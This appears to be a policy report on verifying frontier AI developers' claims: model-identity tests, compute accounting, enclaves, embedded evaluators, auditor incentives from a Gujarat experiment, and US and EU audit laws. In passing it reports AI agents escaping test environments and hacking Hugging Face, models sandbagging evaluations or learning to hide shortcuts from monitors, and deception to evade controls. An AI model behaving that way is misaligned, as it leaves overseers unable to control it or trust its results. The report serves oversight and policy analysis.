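Swapping the model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) tests for this by counting individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce. Legitimate settings, such as how much randomness a service allows, shift all the answers together, so the test adjusts for that shift before counting. It needs 200 requests, which cost under 16 cents.

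When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. TokenRhythm also tried adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues' method, and they detected nothing under comparable conditions. But *API-TAIL* also detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. When another provider ran that version, the test detected it 69% of the time.

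*DiFR* gets more evidence from each answer. A model picks its words partly at random, so Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the checker use the same random seed. When the checker recomputes an honest answer, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. The method can reliably detect within 300 tokens if the provider has compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

Both *API-TAIL* and *DiFR* require a trusted copy of the claimed model, which outsiders do not have for the leading closed models. An auditor without the weights could save answers from the day of the audit and use Gao and colleagues' test to compare them with later ones. This would show that the model had changed, but not whether the change mattered. A dishonest provider can also detect when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025)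 describes how a provider could recognise likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so the auditor's questions need to look like ordinary use.

### Compute accounting

None of these methods would reveal a model that the company never mentioned. To find one, an inspector can use compute accounting, which compares the work the company says its chips did with the work they could have done.

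According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors verifying a rule on large-scale AI have to confirm that the declared models and outputs came from the declared work, and that the models have the required properties. They also have to confirm that nobody used a known data centre for undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Compute accounting deals with undeclared work at known data centres.

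Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 100,000 × 720 = 72 million chip-hours. The company declares the following uses:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 36 |
| Declared training runs | 18 |
| Smaller experiments and tests | 9 |
| Idle or under repair | 6 |
| Unexplained | 3 |
| Total | 72 |

Whether 3 million unexplained chip-hours in a month matter depends on the size of the run the inspector is worried about. Baker and colleagues concentrate on work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A run on 3,000 chips for two months would take 3,000 × 24 × 60 ≈ 4.3 million chip-hours. Two such months would leave 6 million chip-hours unexplained, which is only about 4% of the total but enough to hide the run.

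If each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, that hidden run comes to about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A run at California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would need about 28 million chip-hours, so the company would have to hide 3 million chip-hours a month for more than nine months.

The accounts also have to be accurate. A 5% error in measuring the total is 3.6 million chip-hours a month, more than the unexplained amount. The larger the company, the more easily a dangerous run fits within the same percentage error. A company can also hide work by exaggerating its declared jobs, for example by reporting 18 million chip-hours for training that needed 15 million. Inspectors therefore have to estimate what each job should have used and rerun part of the work.

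Verifiers could check the company's figures with devices that intercept data moving between chips, or with sensors that record power use. Finding hidden data centres requires other evidence, such as satellite images, suppliers' records and financial audits. Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews, intelligence work and programmes that protect whistleblowers. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company.

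### Checking a promise to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less careful rivals, so companies want a neutral party to confirm that everyone is following the same rules.

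Anthropic's promise not to pre-train its next model until at least January would be a natural test case. An inspector would need a list of every chip the company owns or rents, and would check it for any unexplained block of chip time big enough for pre-training. To verify the company's 14-day wait before using a new model in research, the inspector could use a hash-chained log of when training ended and when researchers first ran the model, provided that the company and the inspector had agreed what counts as the end of training.

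Even a perfect account of the chips would miss some kinds of progress. If researchers find an algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing power, a company can stay within a fixed limit and still train a model that would previously have taken twice the limit. It could find such algorithms through small experiments, which compute accounting mostly doesn't cover. It could also keep improving an existing model with further training, which would not break a promise about pre-training.

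Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors can confirm a model took fewer than a set number of operations without knowing whether the limit reduces the danger. To find out whether progress had slowed, inspectors would also need to track what the company's models can do, as METR did when it estimated how quickly Anthropic's were improving.

### What works at frontier scale

Hash-chained logs take little compute at any scale. Tests of a model's identity also work on large models, provided the checker has a trusted copy of the model or its earlier answers for comparison.

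Enclaves have improved quickly. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described GPU enclaves as limited to one chip at a time. By June, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, had measured their performance on up to eight Nvidia B200 chips in a single machine. A well-configured enclave reduced a running model's output by about 1 to 3% and slowed training by 10 to 13%. Poor settings increased the slowdown to 30 or 40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they did not test whether the enclaves were secure.

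A frontier training run may use thousands of chips across many machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a research meeting held that May, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the biggest models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also calls running a large model entirely inside enclaves impractical. Alternatively, the company can commit to a record of its work before an auditor picks random parts to recheck.

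Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model, so verifiers could in principle check the calculation without trusting the chip. Karvonen and colleagues cite an older system that would have needed about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Newer systems are much faster, and researchers at the workshop thought real-time proofs for frontier models might be possible within a few years.

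Nobody has shown that proof of training works for a frontier model. Baker and colleagues list detecting faked data and code among the unsolved problems, and they expect that determined states could get around the chip-based checks and external sensors until research advances considerably. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits infeasible in January 2026, partly because of these gaps.

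### Authentic records of unsafe work

Better tools would not make the recorded work any safer. The unaltered log for checkpoint A would be excellent evidence that the company had used a model for 21 hours before its evaluation ended. If a model sandbagged inside an enclave, the chip would still produce a valid signature for the misleadingly low score. A complete training transcript might include a correctly dated and hashed record of a penalty on the model's written reasoning that taught the model to hide its shortcuts, but an inspector would have to know why the penalty was dangerous to catch the problem.

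## Who inspects, who pays and who decides what is published

An inspector who recognises a dangerous record also has to be willing to report it, which can be hard when the company under inspection chose and pays the inspector. Peanut Corporation and the melon grower Jensen Farms both paid for the audits that rated them "superior". Those cases don't show how much the payment mattered, since an auditor can also miss a problem through carelessness or lack of skill. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of auditors' incentives directly.

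### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required the more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for this work. Doing it properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. The low price suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

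Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The rest kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Hardly any | A second team remeasures a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
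| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well the two teams' readings match |

To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent teams to remeasure pollution at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the old system's audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they probably aroused less suspicion than very low ones would have.

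Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of 80%. The researchers still found the improvement when they looked at audit firms working under both systems at the same time and compared each firm's work under one with its work under the other. The new system had therefore changed how firms behaved, not just attracted more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the usual spread of readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They also had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

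Duflo and colleagues can credit these results only to the whole package, because every factory in the new system got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and some non-experimental evidence suggests that it improved reporting further. They also argue that each part depends on the others. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from paying its auditor on the side. Repeat checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient so that factories would hire them again. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. The experiment is therefore weak support for reforming AI audits by changing only who pays.

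Repeat checks would transfer to AI most easily where an evaluator has tested a model's outputs, because a second team can rerun a sample of the tests. They would be harder to apply to an inspection of how a company works, because two competent inspectors can interview the same engineer and disagree about whether a training decision was reasonable, and no measurement can settle the disagreement.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

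AI developers still choose their own evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies promised in September 2026 to give some evaluators employee-like access, as a first step towards slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his pledge on September 12. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had employee-like access. The company has also made arrangements with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

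OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of most of the assignments. The table lists these assignments alongside METR's assessment of Anthropic from August to October.

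| Evaluator | What it assesses | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up the company's research | Data on test scores, computing power, staff and AI use; about fifteen interviews |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, some researchers |
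| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models and their chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety arguments |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | The internal activity of models |

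In its assessment at Anthropic, METR asked about the whole organisation, while its first assignment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Within that run, however, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, which makes it harder for OpenAI to steer the evaluators away from a problem.

### How close the access is to an employee's

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

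The limits on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

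OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her answer concerns how far evaluators can look into an agreed topic, but Von Arx had complained that they need to hear about problems outside it, because employees "tell you what you're missing".

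Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and useful topics when nobody was forcing it to. But he concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge and instead presented the terms as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. The published terms support his conclusion, since an employee would not normally need permission to talk to colleagues or be shut out of the company's messaging system.

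The December dispute between Apollo and OpenAI was about whether OpenAI was honouring even the narrower terms. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the full scope of the assessment. Faisal reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this mischaracterised the "initial access" the company had intended to give, and accused Meinke of trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Chen's wording leaves room for OpenAI to widen the access later. In a memo, Nightingale judged the access on offer insufficient to assess the claims Apollo had set out to check.

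According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said before the dispute that the pilot did not meet Apollo's own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. In September, it had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the findings little weight.

### Payment

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although the company covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Refusing a fee removes one of the pressures that auditors in Gujarat faced, but others remain, because OpenAI chose Transluce and controls what the team sees. The two organisations also plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Any evaluator in that position has some reason not to upset its host, even without a fee.

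Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. The work may well improve OpenAI's models, but it will help outsiders verify the company's claims less than an assessment designed for the public would.

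Accenture, which is now evaluating Anthropic, has a different commercial interest. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help large businesses adopt Claude, so it has a stake in Claude's reputation. Accountants have long faced the same conflict when they sell consulting services to companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that the United States responded to accounting scandals by legally restricting the other services that auditors may sell to those companies.

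### Redaction and publication

Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's account of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo plans two public reports, each covering methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

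Transluce has editorial control of its report and similar rights to describe OpenAI's redactions. But it has agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a much stricter limit. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a research model that was not meant for release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it would have to leave the finding out of its public report.

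The complete findings will still reach someone other than the managers, because Transluce will send an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then compare what evaluators found with what the company let them publish. This can protect the public only if the committee is willing to overrule the company, and outsiders would not normally see it do so.

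METR has also let companies decide which non-public evidence it could publish. It did so in its report on four developers and in its assessment of Anthropic's research, where Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence.

Companies have good reasons to redact some details. Rivals could copy a training method, and attackers could use a detailed account of a weak safeguard. But a reader who sees a conclusion without the evidence has to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so the more a company redacts, the more independent its evaluator needs to be.

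A company may also want time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a period, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software makers this time so that customers have a fix before criminals learn of the flaw. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a company broke its own rules, since publishing it would not help an attacker. A long delay can also leave a finding out of date, as happened with METR's November review of models that Anthropic had been using in July.

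### Disagreement and exit

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact there, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. It has promised to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its published terms do not cover what happens if either side ends the pilot early.

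An evaluator's strongest remaining sanction is to complain in public or withdraw. Withdrawing would embarrass the company, but it would also end the evaluator's access and leave the question unanswered. A company that expects its evaluators to value access highly can therefore refuse many requests before they withdraw. In Gujarat, by contrast, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure.

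OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. Other industries use such periods to stop auditors from taking a job at a company soon after inspecting it. They would be useful in AI because evaluators and developers recruit people with much the same skills.

### Familiarity, scarcity and security

Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may start to see its problems as the staff do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it impossible to stay impartial. Their experiment is somewhat reassuring, because better incentives changed what auditors reported. But those auditors visited a factory for about a day at a time, so they had little chance to form relationships with the staff.

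The usual remedy is to replace the inspectors regularly. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. The 29% rate of false reports arose under that rule, so rotation alone was not enough. Rotation also has a drawback in AI, where a new inspector may need weeks to understand a company's training systems. Transluce's six weeks leave little time for inspectors to become friends with the company's staff or learn its systems.

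There are also few AI evaluators to rotate between. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were auditing factories, enough for the researchers to assign them at random. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on METR, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public believes about both companies. Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight partly because the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models. That shortage affects private organisations too, and is a reason to train more evaluators. In the short run, the scarcity of evaluators may strengthen METR's bargaining position, since a company that lost METR's cooperation would struggle to find a replacement with the same standing.

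Giving outsiders deep access also creates another place where secrets can be stolen. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models. The models were public, so the theft exposed no developer's secrets, but the attackers later returned to probe METR systematically. To lower the risk of theft, OpenAI has evaluators work on its premises, and Transluce will use devices that OpenAI supplies. These arrangements do lower the risk, but they could also let OpenAI see what the evaluators are examining. An evaluator investigating possible deception by OpenAI would want to keep its notes where the company couldn't see them.

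Some critics object to the evaluators themselves, alleging that several AI safety organisations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed much of its money to AI risk. If evaluators share a belief that AI is extremely dangerous, they might exaggerate their findings. METR's record does not fit that suspicion well. In 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found parts of the company's argument poor.

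Shared beliefs could also have the opposite effect, if evaluators go easy on a company whose staff they know and whose aims they support. METR's agreement with Anthropic cannot rule that out. Using evaluators from different backgrounds and publishing enough of the evidence for a sceptic to check would both help with both worries. Accenture has no obvious connection to the movement, but its business with Anthropic gives it a conflict of interest that METR does not share.

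### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees, including alignment and safety researchers. The company said an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and it accused them of sharing confidential material with METR outside the established procedure. The three dispute the accusation and responded with a joint open letter.

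An employer can reasonably object if staff give its secrets to outsiders, even to an organisation it works with. A company can also use a confidentiality rule to punish people who report a danger. Outsiders cannot tell which happened here without knowing what the three shared and whether they had tried the approved route first.

Whoever is right, other employees now know that OpenAI will dismiss people it believes bypassed that route to speak to an evaluator, and some may say less in interviews as a result. The Volkswagen employee who talked to regulators and Dinesh Thakur, who reported Ranbaxy, would probably not have spoken if the companies had chosen the interviewees.

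Apollo's terms also prevent it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, and Apollo can still use an employee's remark to decide which records to ask for. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. But an employee whose account would embarrass OpenAI would have to rely on OpenAI to confirm it, or on Apollo getting access to records that prove it.

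Evaluators could reduce this problem by interviewing a random sample of staff as well as those the company suggests. It is much harder to guess who revealed a problem when fifty people have spoken to the evaluators than when three have. The company would also have to agree not to ask who revealed it, and staff would have to believe that the company would keep to that agreement.

### Whether companies act on the findings

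Even an honest, well-informed and public report may have no effect. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. It covered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings, of which 211 concerned a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

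They judged 179 of these findings to be significant risks. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly to the finding.

Companies may still have acted on the other 154. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a new safeguard without crediting those who had shown it was needed, would count as not having responded. Companies often have reason to stay silent, since describing a repair can reveal the weakness. The 86% figure is therefore better evidence about what outsiders can confirm than about how often companies act. An evaluator who reports a danger usually cannot point to public proof that the company dealt with it.

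The definition also leaves out some useful responses, such as correcting a poor safety argument, which helps readers but does not itself make a model safer. For example, after criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and published an updated review reflecting the planned changes. METR said it would revise its review again if anything in the final version changed its opinion.

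Governments did little more with the findings. Casper and colleagues documented some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, but binding action in only one case. They compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, medicines and finance, and recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to a finding, correct the problem and let someone verify the fix.

In drug manufacturing, a company that receives a warning letter from the FDA normally has 15 working days to explain in writing how it will correct each violation. The FDA publishes the letter, can return to inspect the factory, and can block imports from a foreign plant in the meantime. The AI evaluators METR and Apollo can ask for a reply to their findings, but they have no power to block a model's use while they wait.

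## What current laws and pledges require to be inspected

In December 2026, no American law in force required an AI developer to let an independent auditor examine its records. California required large developers to publish their safety practices, and a similar New York law was due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois had passed the first audit requirement, which was due to start in 2028. The European Commission could already demand documents from developers and test their models itself. Federal arrangements in the United States were officially voluntary.

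| Regime | Start | What the developer must show, and to whom | What outsiders examine | Who can demand records | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Safety framework and model reports, to the public; incidents and summaries of internal-use risks, to the state | The company's own documents | The Attorney General, by subpoena in an investigation | $1 million per violation |
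| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Much the same, plus a registration statement | The company's own documents | A state office, which can add reporting duties | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit report | Process, mainly compliance and internal controls | The auditor | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
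| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | 2028 and 2029 | Nothing; the duties fall on auditors | Process, if a company chooses an audit | The auditor, by agreement | Removal of the auditor from a state register |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025; Commission's powers from August 2, 2026 | Tests, risk assessments and serious incidents, to the Commission | Outputs and process | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
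| US order of June 2026 | June 2026 | Models before release, to the federal government | Mainly outputs | Nobody | None |
| US accord of September 2026 | First deadlines December 31, 2026 | That it has hired an auditor and set up internal controls | Not specified | The auditor, by agreement | None |

Neither the state laws nor the EU's rules on general-purpose models give officials a right to enter a developer's premises, whereas FDA inspectors can enter a drug factory.

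### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earn over $500 million a year. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and explain why it made the change. With each new model it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It must also report how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not have to involve any.

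Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and large ones must regularly send summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it is excluded. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report an event like it would probably depend on this exception. The agents were taking a hacking test, but not one designed to make them deceive OpenAI.

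*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the thinking behind the law. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The statute provides much less for this verification than for the companies' own practices and disclosures. It gives officials no power to order an audit or demand the test logs behind a published summary. They can compare a company's documents with one another, read incident reports and listen to employees, whom the law protects if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. The Attorney General can also sue and, under California's general law on state investigations, can subpoena internal records before doing so. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, so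 a later investigation could examine it.

California lawmakers considered a draft that would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law does not require these audits. According to another analysis, from the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure.

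### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act close to California's law.

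Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. The more important difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets this office write rules adding reporting or publication duties, for example about what a company learned after an incident. New York could therefore ask for more evidence as officials discover what is missing, without passing another law. The Act does not mention audits.

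### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its two central duties start later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish a framework and begin hiring an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. They must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

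The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, model reports and public statements, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. This is process-based verification against a standard that the company largely wrote itself. If a framework promises one automated test before internal use, the auditor can confirm that the test ran, but a weak test would not in itself be a violation. The Act also sets no minimum depth for the audit, such as one of the AI Assurance Levels.

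Auditors may still need to test models. The Act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor might be unable to tell whether a statement is false without rerunning the evaluation behind it. The Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but does not specify whether this covers model weights or the right to run tests. A company can also require auditors to read material on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Without notes, an auditor would struggle to reconstruct a sequence of events from several logs, as the inspector of checkpoint A had to do.

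State officials will see less than the auditor, because the company sends them the redacted report and may keep the redactions even if they ask for the full version. The officials will therefore depend on the auditor's judgement, much as the public does.

The company also chooses and pays that auditor. The Act forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other, as well as any payment that depends on the result. These rules would exclude some obvious conflicts of interest, but it is unclear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic counts as a financial interest. The rules do not include the random assignment, central payment and repeat checks that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

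Employees who talk to the auditor may also be taking a risk. The whistleblower section protects staff who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list independent auditors. California's SB 53 has a similar list, so its new protections would not clearly cover an employee who took a concern directly to an evaluator such as METR.

### California's rules for auditors

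California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law explicitly does not require any developer to undergo an audit. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

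SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory's test of how well a model writes attack code would probably not meet that definition on its own. But the criteria for designating an expert auditor focus on skill at assessing the risks of AI systems in operation, and such a laboratory might have more of that skill than an accounting firm.

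Both laws became milder in the legislature. An early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed in injury lawsuits that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care. That would have made a certificate valuable and given companies a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but not conclusive. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

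Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects more rules to follow and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. No state audit duty begins before 2028, so Gluck's prediction will come true only if legislators pass more laws or companies volunteer for audits.

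### The EU's AI Act

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to those that may pose a systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations does. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers one way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model that explains the tests and why the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Meta declined to sign the Code but is still bound by the Act.

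The Commission gained its powers to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents from a developer. It can then evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois.

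It is less certain how far these powers apply to research. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

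Article 2 excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model, and that the test was meant to stay isolated. The Commission could reply that other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and that an attack on another company's servers took place in the real world. OpenAI might answer that an accidental escape is not a real-world test.

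If OpenAI won that argument, the Commission would have little power over models that a company uses only for its own research. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, but California receives only summaries and would have to open an investigation to see the evidence behind them.

### Federal access and the White House accord

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. AISI's Zero Energy test took five months to prepare, so 30 days would leave time mainly for tests that already exist. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare,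 October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies may therefore have a strong reason to cooperate even though the framework carries no penalty.

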